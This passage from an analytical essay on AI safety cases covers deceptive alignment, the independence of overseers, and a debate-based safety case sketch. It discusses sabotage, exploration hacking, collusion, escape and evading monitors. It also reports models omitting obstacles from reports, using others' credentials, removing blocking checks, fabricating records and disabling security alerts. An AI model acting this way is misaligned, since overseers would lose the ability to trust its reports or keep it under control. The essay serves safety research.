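The comparison fails for a deceptively aligned system because the proof assumes that the imperfection has no influence on whether the complex channel fails. Unlike a flawed shutdown circuit, a system with a hidden goal may deliberately bring about the emergency in which its flaw matters. The chance of reaching the hole may then be close to 1, and a good training record does not show otherwise. The product is still a reasonable bound for holes that come from ordinary lapses, such as the accounting agent's panic before an audit.

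The evidence is also harder to get. Engineers can take the simple channel apart, whereas the property is a fact about the same huge network that contains all of the system's skills. Littlewood and Rushby would support a claim of perfection with a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and failure-free tests. But a proof is only as good as its specification, and deception still has no formal specification. Littlewood and Rushby also say that if a test reveals a failure, the claim is destroyed and engineers must replace the whole channel. Developers who patched the model instead of replacing it would be breaking this rule.

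A small program outside the network is a more convincing simple channel. A program enforcing the payment cap mentioned earlier could be short enough to verify, and the agent's training would not alter it. It would also raise false alarms, which Littlewood and Rushby count as a real drawback, because either channel can stop the system unnecessarily.

They also advise that such a monitor should check the safety goals of the whole system, since critical software usually meets its detailed requirements but the requirements themselves are often faulty. For the accounting agent, that would mean comparing the ledger with the bank's records rather than checking that the agent followed its instructions. No such monitor can recognise every kind of deception, so it can protect only the parts of the property that someone has managed to define.

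### Ways to separate the halves

Using different overseers for the reward and the check seems the simplest remedy, but choosing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a 2026 paper on the same question, suggests looking at how models were produced rather than who sells them.

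A weaker checker can be the better choice. As a rough illustration, suppose the model that supplies the reward is wrong 8% of the time. A second leading model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56 would catch about 40% of the first model's errors. A small open model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would catch about 55%. Dung and Mai make the general point that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions. However, the small model would also object to about a third of the correct decisions, compared with less than 4% for the leading model, and someone would have to review the objections.

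People are another source of different errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, people are slow, and their checks help only with work they can judge.

Developers can also keep one check out of training. This removes most of the pressure to evade that check, but not any blind spot it shares with the reward. Hubinger suggested making the adversary a separate system with a very restricted job, such as proving theorems about the model, so that its training data would be too limited to teach it complex deception. Developers would still have to show that the adversary was acceptable, though he hoped this would be easier than the original problem.

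Checks of different kinds give more protection. The nuclear industry often uses protection channels that measure physically different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Similarly, one half of a safety argument might rely on judging the system's outputs and the other on inspecting the network's interior. A persuasive false report could fool every judge of outputs without affecting what the interior inspection finds, but a system that knew about both checks might try to defeat both.

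None of these measures will catch a mistaken specification if every overseer works from the same document. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person, and dismiss their independence as "syntactic only". A company and its regulator might do better to write separate definitions of what counts as deceiving an overseer and then compare them.

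Commercial haste is the hardest cause to separate out, because a company in a hurry is likely to drop the extra overseer as well. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects, which face less competitive pressure, may be better placed to use the expensive techniques. Regulators can also limit how much credit a developer gets for having two safeguards. British nuclear guidance recommends that no assessment put the probability of a common-cause fault below one in 100,000, however good the evidence seems. If the limit for AI systems were, hypothetically, 0.01, a developer who multiplied 0.1 by 0.05, as in the earlier example, and claimed a risk of 0.005 would have to report about 0.015.

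## Published safety cases that use the division

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise construction have since adopted them. Since 2024, AI researchers have been writing sketches of safety cases, which set out the argument a developer might one day make and mark where evidence is missing.

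*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2025, is the closest thing to a written-out version of the combined argument. It has an average-case half and a worst-case half, but divides them differently from Christiano. In the average-case half, training with debate as its signal has to keep the agent's error rate low. In the worst-case half, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as it could, and argue that the agent's surroundings can tolerate it.

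### A research agent in a sealed data centre

The case covers a slightly superhuman AI agent that a company uses internally for AI research. Staff may ask it conceptual and empirical questions, such as how best to store context when a model operates a computer, but none that involve value judgements. Each question would take a person 5 to 15 days to answer, not counting the time experiments take to run.

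The company runs two copies of the model. One, the oracle, discusses ideas and research plans with staff but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors these conversations. The other, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it use the machines freely for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre so that the agent cannot build up a plan across runs.

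Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about sabotage, in which the agent fakes data, designs misleading experiments or hides bugs in its code. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate and continues the training during use. A model that predicts human judgement decides a debate about every action, and the company updates the agent every $k$ steps. The company checks the finished paper more strictly. It trains another version of the model to assess the paper, holds $n$ debates about it, and uses the paper only if every debate is decided in its favour.

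### Four claims

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as anyone could.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$, during use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

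The safety cases based on debate mainly assume that the agent does not hold back during training, that debaters cannot win with flawed arguments nobody can refute, and that human judges are reliable on the questions that reach them.

To support the first claim, a developer could prove that good enough debaters exist and observe that further training brings little improvement. But training might have converged on the wrong policy, most likely through exploration hacking, in which the agent avoids trying behaviour that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues call their view that this is the main danger "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for evidence blank. They want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the agent is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably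 not holding back. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and strongly expect to need new methods for looking inside the network. An exploration guarantee avoids the need to define scheming, which is much vaguer than forgone reward, but it is useful only to the extent that the reward is accurate.

The second claim concerns that accuracy. People cannot check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of an imaginary procedure, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge assess each branch. M would be infeasible to run. A single debate follows one branch, much as one game between strong Go players follows one line of play and still shows who is better.

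M can also fail. Researchers may be unable to defend step by step some things they know from long experience, which would make the agent less useful. More seriously, a debater might use one word in two senses. If "safe" means "passed the tests" in one branch and "harmless" in another, each branch can look sound although the conclusion is false, and judges who see only the ends of branches may not notice. Prover-estimator debate, the form used in this safety case, has this problem, though an older form that allows cross-examination avoids it.

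The third claim carries over Christiano's argument about online training. With an imperfect signal, the bound on total loss becomes

$$O\!\left(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon'\, T\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can lose and $T$ is the number of decisions. In the invented example with $\rho = 10^{-9}$, the first term came to 0.01. The second reaches the same size if the agent is wrong a tenth of the time, and it grows in proportion to $T$, like the loss from a biased overseer.

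### How many bad actions sabotage would take

Nobody knows where the reward signal fails, so the fourth claim assumes that the agent is a fully competent adversary and that the signal misses all its errors. The claim holds if the agent cannot take $Z$ bad actions in one run, where $Z$ is the smallest number that would achieve sabotage. The evidence would be a calculation from the error rate and the number of actions.

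As a made-up example, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, each action has a 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is two, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in 20,000.

An adversary has no reason to spread its errors out. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the next one also has an error rate of 0.1%. Retraining would normally cut the bad run short, but the signal does not catch these errors, so training would not respond to them. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on the errors in every run. Debate training limits only the average, and getting from that to a limit on every run takes something close to a worst-case guarantee.

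The repeated debates about the finished paper help, but holding more of them cannot catch a misconception that every judge shares.

### The six premises in this case

| Premise | Where the sketch deals with it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No claim about the agent; a sealed data centre takes its place | Whether the seal holds, and what the oracle could talk staff into |
| Correction | Claims 1 and 3 | How to show that the agent is not holding back in training |
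| Signal | Claim 2 | Systematic errors by human judges, and by the model that imitates them |
| Recoverability | Claim 4 | The size of $Z$, and sabotage spread thinly over many runs |
| Preservation | Claim 3, for the error rate only | Whether updates make each bad action more dangerous |
| Independence | No claim | Judges and models shared by the training and the check |

A contained agent with few opportunities to do harm does not need to be trustworthy on every input, so the missing property matters less than it seems, provided the containment works. Buhl and colleagues argue only the sabotage case in detail, leaving two other threats, malicious code in the agent's output and escape from the data centre, for similar arguments. The company would need a separate safety case for the oracle, covering persuasion and blackmail, and would also have to show that the two copies could not secretly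 coordinate.

Buhl and colleagues accept in a footnote that a developer may also need evidence of a small worst-case property, namely that the agent will not tamper with its own safeguards, for example by switching off online training. A low average error rate cannot provide this evidence, because one successful attempt would violate the property, and neither can a sealed data centre.

Online training may also complicate preservation by improving the agent's abilities, so that it can commit sabotage in fewer steps. $Z$ could then fall to the error rate even if the error rate stays constant.

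The judge may not be independent of the agent, because it is also a trained model and might collude with the agent. Separate runs might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because they all use the same underlying system. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining their argument with independent arguments, for instance from staged temptations or the network's internals. They present each claim as true or false but say that a real case should use probabilities. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims were independent, the whole argument would hold with a probability of about 66%.

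They judge that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques", though they remain hopeful about the research. Their domain is probably favourable, since they chose questions on which they expected people to have less systematic bias. But Bowkis and colleagues expect expert reviewers of safety research to make shared mistakes, so even this advantage is open to doubt.

### Extending the case to high stakes

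The third and fourth claims both fail in a high-stakes setting, where retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They see this safety case as useful for an early, carefully confined system that does the alignment research needed for later ones.

The paper also suggests having the agent propose many candidate actions and using debate to judge them before any takes effect, so that errors occur in the proposals instead of in the world. According to the paper, this might be enough to repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth. Like the payment cap for the hypothetical accounting agent, it works on harm that somebody can recognise beforehand. If every candidate shares an error that the judges miss, having more candidates doesn't help.

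The other idea is that the evidence for low error rates might support a stronger conclusion. A method for finding "bad contexts", situations in which the model would answer differently, could help produce training data that resemble real use. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that a theorem limiting the error rate would justify putting significant weight on the system being aligned outright, and that human mistakes may be rarer where the consequences are worse. These are guesses about which systems training tends to produce. A system that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving would have the same low error rate, so the theorem could not rule it out. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in these techniques.

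### What developers claim for their own models

The companies' documents from 2025 and 2026 require less than this sketch does. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy as requiring an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to "acceptable levels". Under Google's policy, governance bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. Neither policy is worded as a guarantee about every input, since Anthropic's allows some risk and Google's threshold depends on someone having measured a capability.

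Google DeepMind also committed in 2025 to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues, in the company's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, call the kind of reasoning in the debate sketch an "incentives" argument. Such an argument infers from a system's high performance in training that it is approximately aligned. This is an average-case conclusion because the alignment is only approximate.

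On 28 September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the documents it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on the framework. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include that developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, and keep records that agents cannot alter. Developers should also use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically.

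These measures correspond fairly well to the premises. Better tasks and graders improve the signal, hidden reasoning reduces the pressure on a model to disguise its intentions, and monitoring and containment keep mistakes recoverable. The guidelines also list "worst-case stress tests" under the measurement of alignment. But a stress test shows only how a model behaved in the hardest conditions the testers thought of, so passing one falls well short of establishing a property that holds everywhere.

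In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the full version a good aspirational list but doubted that all of it together would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced intelligence. One of his worries is the enumeration of residual risks, which is fair, since a list covers only the risks somebody thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. That is clearly the right way to count for the worst-case property, because a foiled attempt to deceive an overseer violates the property just as a successful one does.

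By November OpenAI had published a fuller account of which safeguards it relies on at each stage, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it cannot yet "fully rely on alignment" to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As models gain wider access, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It now cuts whole training clusters off from the internet, which is closer to the sealed data centre in the debate sketch. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, which is evidence against basing the fourth claim on the data centre's seal.

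The order of reliance is sensible, but it makes the safety case depend most on evidence of alignment when the model can do the most damage, and that evidence consists of test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

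Comparison with its predecessor had also counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was worse at telling users honestly what it had and had not done. A rule that each model should be about as good as the last does not limit the rate of deception. OpenAI released the 6.2 models even though they did worse on one measure of honesty, though leaving out an obstacle may be carelessness rather than deceit. thezvi adds that if tests become more misleading as models improve, equal scores mean the newer model is actually worse.

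### Measuring what nobody can test exhaustively

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, addresses the gap between measurement and guarantee most directly. It says that OpenAI cannot test a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies: fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour.

The fixed tests seem better at ranking models than at predicting their behaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave best when it knows it is being watched. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, but a safety case needs the absolute rate, and here the test underestimated how often these models respected warnings.

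Observing real use covers more situations but can miss rare failures. In one observed case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. If the agent honestly misread the instruction, it crossed no bright line, but it still removed alerts that overseers relied on to notice problems. A guarantee that forbids only deliberate interference with oversight therefore does not fully establish the combined argument's correction premise.

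The auditors most closely resemble Christiano's adversary. They have a large computing budget, can change the task and the environment, and adapt each attempt to the model's previous response. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Fabricating records in this way crosses a bright line, so the property does not hold for the models that did it. When a model passes, the value of the audit depends on how likely the auditors were to find an existing fault, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

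Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. Such tests would make the measured rates more realistic, but the rates would still be the same kind of evidence.

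### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. The usual reason for adopting safety cases is that they have worked in dangerous industries, but that reason no longer holds if AI researchers leave out the techniques that made them work.

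They mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, but many AI versions argue only that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. They also found a template for cyber risks that attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it.

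The debate sketch avoids part of this problem because its central evidence is how developers train the system, and its notation requires an argument linking each claim to its evidence. It is weaker on the stages before deployment. It barely covers harm that the agent might do while it is still learning, and the 2026 incidents at OpenAI happened during evaluation and training. OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but leave out deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by stage, since decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The November overview partly answers their objection by including reviews from research through to release.

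The sketches can be defended as research tools. Buhl and colleagues say writing theirs clarified their thinking and gave them ideas for research, and a document with blank evidence boxes is unlikely to be mistaken for a certificate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic objection, arguing that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a proper safety case is for. They share his worry about "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

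Their alternative starts from a list of hazards. Developers try to eliminate each one, reduce those they cannot eliminate, and record the remaining risk and the name of whoever accepts it. Feakins and colleagues admit that the usual method of multiplying probability by severity fails for human extinction, because the severity would appear infinite and no probability would be small enough. British practice avoids this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

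This approach gives the worst-case half of the combined argument less support than one might hope. Littlewood and Rushby would mainly want formal proof behind a claim of perfection. Feakins and colleagues expect formal proof to struggle with large neural networks, given that engineers have long doubted its practicality for much simpler software. As an example of risk reduction, they cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against covert action, and suggest that a developer might accept the residual risk. Accepting it is reasonable for a valve that sometimes sticks, but a system that acts covertly may have some control over when it fails.
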